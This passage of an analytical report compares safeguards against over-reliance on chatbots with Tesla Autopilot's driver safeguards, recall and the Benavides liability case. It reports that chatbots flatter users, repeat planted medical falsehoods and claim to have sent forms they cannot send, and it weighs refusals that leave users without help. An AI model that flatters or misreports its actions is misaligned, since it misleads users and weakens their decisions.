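A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of 116 pupils, a two-hour workshop improved scores on a science task. The pupils asked more follow-up questions and judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Training should aim for better judgement because it can reduce both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. It is uncertain how long the improvement lasts. The physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions were flawed.

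Training can also change which questions people intend to ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without a university education an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both reduced people's intention to ask it about higher-risk problems, but not lower-risk ones. However, the trial measured intentions rather than behaviour, and many drivers who know the rules still look at their phones.

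### Break reminders

A break reminder interrupts a long session to suggest that the user rest. Rest should help users who check less carefully as they tire, but do little for those who are complacent.

Most chats for advice end before a break reminder would appear. Someone who asks for an appeal deadline and gets the wrong date may close the chat within two minutes. Break reminders may still limit how long a lonely or distressed person spends with a chatbot, and some lawmakers want to require them for that reason. It is unclear whether they make anyone less likely to follow wrong advice. A trial could test this by planting the same errors before and after a reminder and comparing how many people catch them.

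### Changing the model instead of the user

All of these measures try to get users to catch wrong answers. A company can also change the model so that it gives fewer of them, much as a carmaker could improve the brakes instead of the alerts.

One safeguard is to make the model decline to answer when it doesn't know. If a user asked 100 of Artificial Analysis's hard factual questions and followed four-fifths of the wrong answers, they would act on about 18 wrong answers from Claude Fable 5.1 but only 4 from Gemini 4 Carbon, which guesses less. However, Carbon would also give about nine fewer right answers. This calculation assumes that users do something sensible after a refusal, but they might instead guess or ask a chatbot more willing to answer.

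Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put false medical details into questions for chatbots. The chatbots often repeated these details and invented explanations for conditions that do not exist. Adding a one-line caution to the prompt cut these errors sharply, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*. Cautioning the model had a clearer effect than most of the cautions given to people.

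Removing flattery also changed what people intended to do, which warning labels did not reliably achieve. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model were less willing to repair it than people who used a model that did not flatter. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

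But people rated the flattering model's answers higher and were more likely to say they would use that model again. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings would tend to bring the flattery back.

### Referral and a car's map

A chatbot can also refer the user to a professional. Anthropic says it uses both training and product features for this. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* says that when someone mentions suicidal thoughts, Claude should respond with compassion and point them to a helpline, a mental health professional, or trusted friends or family.

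A chatbot that recommends a doctor usually answers the question too, and the user can ignore the recommendation. A map-based limit on a car's automation is stricter because it prevents hands-free steering on unapproved roads, whatever the driver wants. Referral is closer to Tesla's recall, which let drivers keep using Autopilot off highways under stricter conditions.

A chatbot could impose a real limit by refusing whole topics, but it is harder to decide which questions are safe to answer than which roads are safe for a driving system. A headache may need only a glass of water or may be an emergency, and users in the Oxford study of medical advice often left out the details that would have shown which. A strict limit would turn away many people with harmless questions, and loosening it would mean missing some emergencies.

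A chatbot that refuses to answer can also leave the user without help. When the automation switches off, most drivers can drive the car themselves, but a tenant who gets no answer about an eviction notice may have no lawyer to ask. Referral works only if a professional is available and affordable and the user contacts them. A trial should therefore count how many people reach help in time, as well as how often the chatbot recommends it.

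### Evidence from products in use

Nearly everything known about how users respond to safeguards comes from short experiments, and in many of them the AI was wrong half the time. A safeguard that works in such an experiment could lose its effect as users get used to it, as the reminders in cars did, or do more harm than good when most of the AI's advice is right.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to find flattery in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After Anthropic changed the training, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the improvement extended to other subjects.

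This is useful evidence about the model, though it comes from the company that made it. It does not show whether users made better decisions as a result. None of the large chatbot makers seems to have published a comparable figure for how often users follow wrong advice with and without a safeguard.

A company could test a new source display or warning by showing it to a random half of its users. It could later ask some users what they did with the chatbot's answers and have experts check those answers. Starting with recipes and travel plans would avoid most of the ethical problems of experimenting on medical advice.

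### The safeguards compared

The percentages come from different tasks, so they show each safeguard's effect within its own experiment but cannot be used to rank the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer within the advice | Fell from 56% to 44% on LSAT questions, a borderline result | No clear change | Slightly lower ratings |
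| Standing warning | No clear effect | Unclear | Explicit labels lowered trust slightly |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Fell from 56% to 38% on LSAT questions, but not on estimates | May have risen, from 34% to 48% | Poor: lower ratings on every measure |
| Explanation alone | Rose from 78% to 83% | Fell from 33% to 22% | Good |
| Sources alone | Fell from 78% to 68% | Fell from 33% to 27% | Good, but most people never opened one |
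| Explanation and sources | Hardly changed, from 78% to 77% | Fell from 33% to 20% | Best-rated justifications |
| Cognitive forcing before the suggestion | Fell from 64% to 48% on choosing an ingredient | Probably rose slightly | People found it more complex |
| Answer left for the user to work out | Fell from 56% to 37% on LSAT questions | Rose on estimates, from 9% to 33% | Slower and rated less helpful |
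| Prompt to question a plan | No clear gain over no prompt | No clear change | People liked two prompts better than one |
| Selective delay | Unclear | Unclear | Should be better than delaying every answer |
| Feedback with payment | Fell from about 80% to just over half | Unclear | Unclear |
| Short text about AI | No significant fall | Rose | Unclear |
| Two-hour workshop | Pupils judged answers better | Unclear | Unclear |
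| Break reminder | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Model that declines to guess | Should fall, with fewer wrong answers to follow | Unclear, and users get fewer right answers | May seem less helpful |
| Less flattering model | People more willing to repair a conflict | Unclear | People preferred the flattering model |
| Referral to a professional | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on whether help is available |

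## When foreseeable misuse becomes the maker's responsibility

The maker decides which safeguards a product has, but the user usually gets blamed first when supervision fails. US law lets a regulator or jury assign part of the blame to the maker when the failure involved **foreseeable misuse**, which is use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could reasonably have expected.

Makers' responsibility for foreseeable misuse predates driving automation. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court considered pickup truck wheels that had broken after owners overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. The court held that a part can be defective even if it fails because of the owner's abuse, provided the abuse is ordinary and foreseeable. In 2016 NHTSA warned carmakers that an automated system could pose an unreasonable risk if it did not allow for distracted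 drivers.

A feature can therefore work exactly as its engineers intended and still be defective. In the Autopilot case, the alleged defect was mainly in the safeguards around the steering and braking, which let inattentive drivers keep using the system.

### From crash reports to a recall

NHTSA can begin a preliminary evaluation once crash reports suggest a pattern. It can require the maker to hand over data without yet having to show a defect. The next stage is a more detailed engineering analysis. For Autopilot, investigators gathered more crash data, tested cars and had the agency's human-factors specialists assess how the design affected driver supervision, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024).

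They also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems. Drivers of every make get distracted, so inattention alone would not have shown a flaw in Tesla's design. But rivals had stronger controls, which made it harder to argue that the misuse was unavoidable.

To order a recall, NHTSA must find a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and the maker can fight the order in court. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but, after several discussions of the findings, filed a recall in December 2023 without an order, so no judge had to decide whether Autopilot was defective. NHTSA then opened a recall query to check whether the remedy worked, and that query appears to be unfinished.

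The recall came 28 months after the investigation began and more than seven years after the first fatal Autopilot crash in Williston.

### The crash in Key Largo

A recall doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt. They have to settle or sue, as the victims of a 2019 Florida crash did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The account below comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial.

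George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot's maximum speed on that road was 45 mph, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

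McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or warn him about them.

In the three months the driver had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded the lockouts but had not significantly restricted his use of the system. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a one-week suspension after three lockouts would have prevented the crash. Tesla introduced suspensions of that length in the 2023 recall.

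In most fatal Autopilot crashes, investigators have had to guess what the driver believed, but McGee survived and testified. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but he also thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car. Evidently, people can accept that they are responsible for checking a system and still expect no harm if they don't. However, McGee was describing his beliefs after the crash, when he had a reason to share the blame.

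### What the plaintiffs had to show

Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires the safest possible design, and a maker is not liable for every foreseeable accident.

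The plaintiffs mainly criticized Autopilot for working on roads that Tesla's own manual said it was not intended for, and for judging attention by force on the steering wheel. McGee's hand was on the wheel as he reached for his phone. Tesla replied that the Society of Automotive Engineers' guidance let drivers decide where to use such features. Bloom held that following industry standards is evidence of a sound design but is not conclusive.

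Tesla also argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Bloom rejected this because an injury can have more than one legal cause, as long as each contributed substantially. The plaintiffs still had to show that Autopilot's design was probably a substantial cause, and this was the weakest part of their case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. NHTSA's crash data also don't show whether the crashes would have happened without Autopilot. Bloom decided that the plaintiffs' evidence was strong enough for a jury to weigh.

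Tesla said it had no duty to warn people that driving without looking is dangerous, because everyone knows it. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious. In Tesla's survey, nearly 7% of respondents thought the name Autopilot meant the car could drive itself.

### The verdict and the appeal

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded compensation from Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately with the Benavides family, so the suit against Tesla did not release him from responsibility.

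Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December.

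In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that a company should not face punitive damages when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. If the Eleventh Circuit accepted only this argument, it could remove the punitive damages, but Tesla would still owe $42.6 million and the finding that it shared responsibility would stand.

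### Whether the driver alone is to blame

Business groups make the case for blaming the driver in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (July 2026). They argue that McGee was reckless, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that nobody can make a product foolproof. If adding one safety feature exposes a company to liability for leaving out others, companies may add none.

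The brief is most persuasive about automatic braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when it doesn't need to, a risk Ford wanted to avoid at high speed.

The risk of false braking is a less persuasive argument against limiting where Autopilot works or making lockouts longer. GM already limited Super Cruise to certain highways, and Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have limited Autopilot too. Tesla objects that Super Cruise is a poor comparison because it was a hands-free system. A longer lockout would not have made the car brake for obstacles that weren't there, and it would mostly have inconvenienced drivers who kept ignoring warnings.

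Those who favor shared responsibility can also point out that a driver knows only about their own distractions, such as a phone dropped on the floor, while the maker can see from its data that thousands of drivers are ignoring the same warning. The maker can then change the design for all of them. Since people often over-trust a system despite accurate warnings, a maker cannot assume that a warning solves the problem.

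It also matters whether the victims accepted the risk. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander. An adult who ignores a clear warning may have accepted a risk, but the two people beside the Tahoe had not.

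### Binding rules in Europe, recommendations in the US

European regulators set requirements that a car must meet before it goes on sale. Under the EU's distraction-warning rule, which has covered all new cars since July 2026, the car must alert a driver who looks down for more than about three and a half seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. UN Regulation No. 171, also used in Europe, requires makers of driver-assistance systems to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

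US carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and no federal standard covers driver monitoring. NHTSA must therefore wait for evidence of a defect and argue about each system separately. The EU sets the same minimum for every carmaker, though its approach isn't necessarily quicker, since it passed the underlying law in 2019.

In April the NTSB (2026), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, sent recommendations to the Transportation Department, NHTSA and Ford. It wants NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. It also wants these cars to record whether the automation was available, which alerts it gave and what faults occurred. It asked the Transportation Department to issue guidelines that set maximum speeds for these systems and reduce complacency and misuse. It asked Ford to make BlueCruise work only with automatic emergency braking engaged,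 and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit while using it.

The six new recommendations replace several older ones. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB has now closed that request and recorded NHTSA's response as unacceptable. None of the new recommendations includes mileage reporting, so crash rates may stay as hard to calculate as they are now.

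On 10 September, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from this year. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he said NHTSA must make sure that carmakers prevent "foreseeable misuse" and asked whether the agency had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or the driver in sunglasses. His letter does not oblige NHTSA to act. The videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they make it hard for a carmaker to claim that it didn't foresee this misuse.

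### Which of these powers exist for chatbots

| | Level 2 cars in the US | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Makers must report certain crashes | The EU requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California requires reports of a narrow class of severe ones. |
| Power to compel data | NHTSA can demand it from makers | The FTC can demand it under consumer-protection law |
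| Recall | The maker must fix a safety defect free of charge, and NHTSA can review the fix | No formal equivalent, though a maker can change or withdraw a model |
| Performance standard | None for driver monitoring | None for how often users follow wrong advice |

Incident reporting would be the hardest to copy. Carmakers report serious crashes without anyone first deciding whether the system was to blame. Wrong advice produces no signal as clear as an airbag deploying. A tenant who misses a deadline may never connect the loss with a chatbot's advice, and the company is even less likely to hear of it. Reporting could start with events that leave a record, such as hospital treatment after someone followed a chatbot's advice on a drug dose.

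The FTC has the most useful existing power. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which people talk to much as they would to a friend. It opened further inquiries into AI companies in 2026. Its authority covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it can more easily act against a company that makes false claims about accuracy than against one that describes its product honestly but whose users trust it too much.

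A recall should be easier for a chatbot than for a car. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and no regulator checked afterwards whether users had stopped following bad advice.

Some states have required reminders instead. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. New York requires a similar notice that the chatbot is not human, for users of any age. These laws mainly address dependence and distress, and will hardly affect someone who asks one question about a pension and leaves. In the trial of labels on a flattering chatbot, telling people that it was AI had no detectable effect.

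### Lawsuits over what a chatbot said

The best-known suits against chatbot makers concern suicides, not factual mistakes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

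The argument about misuse is clearer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old brought in August 2025 after he died by suicide. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT, noting that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. As with Tesla's manual, the question is whether a company can rely on a rule it could expect many people to break. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages. If that is true, it resembles Tesla's record of McGee's 23 lockouts.

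Suits over everyday advice face other obstacles. A wrong answer that costs someone $500 is rarely worth a lawyer's time. The person harmed is also usually the one who saw the warning and chose to believe the answer, so a jury would lack the sympathy it might feel for a bystander. A parent who gives a child the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would be an exception.

### When the product is general advice

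Courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that product-liability law did not cover the book's contents. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

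The EU's top court reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper column had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product-liability directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI, but its preamble still states that information is not a product.

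A chatbot falls between the guide and the chart. People use it like a book when they ask for its opinion of a novel, and more like an instrument when they ask how many tablets to take. Unlike a book or a chart, it also composes each answer for one person.

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product, one wrong answer can hardly make it defective, because every adviser is sometimes wrong. Foreseeability doesn't help much either, because nearly every kind of harm is foreseeable when a chatbot answers millions of questions. If it gives ten million health answers a week and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, its maker can predict about 1,000 dangerous answers a week, though not which ones. The dispute is therefore about whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

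That is hard to show when a safeguard also has drawbacks. For instance, a model that guesses less may also give fewer right answers. A jury would have to decide whether a user who got no answer was better off, which may depend on whether that user could afford a doctor.

A plaintiff would probably do better to attack a specific design choice than the overall error rate. Flattery is a good candidate, since companies have already built less flattering versions of their own models. Another is letting a chatbot say it has sent a form when it can't send one. In both cases, the plaintiff could point to a workable alternative without having to prove how often a chatbot should be right.
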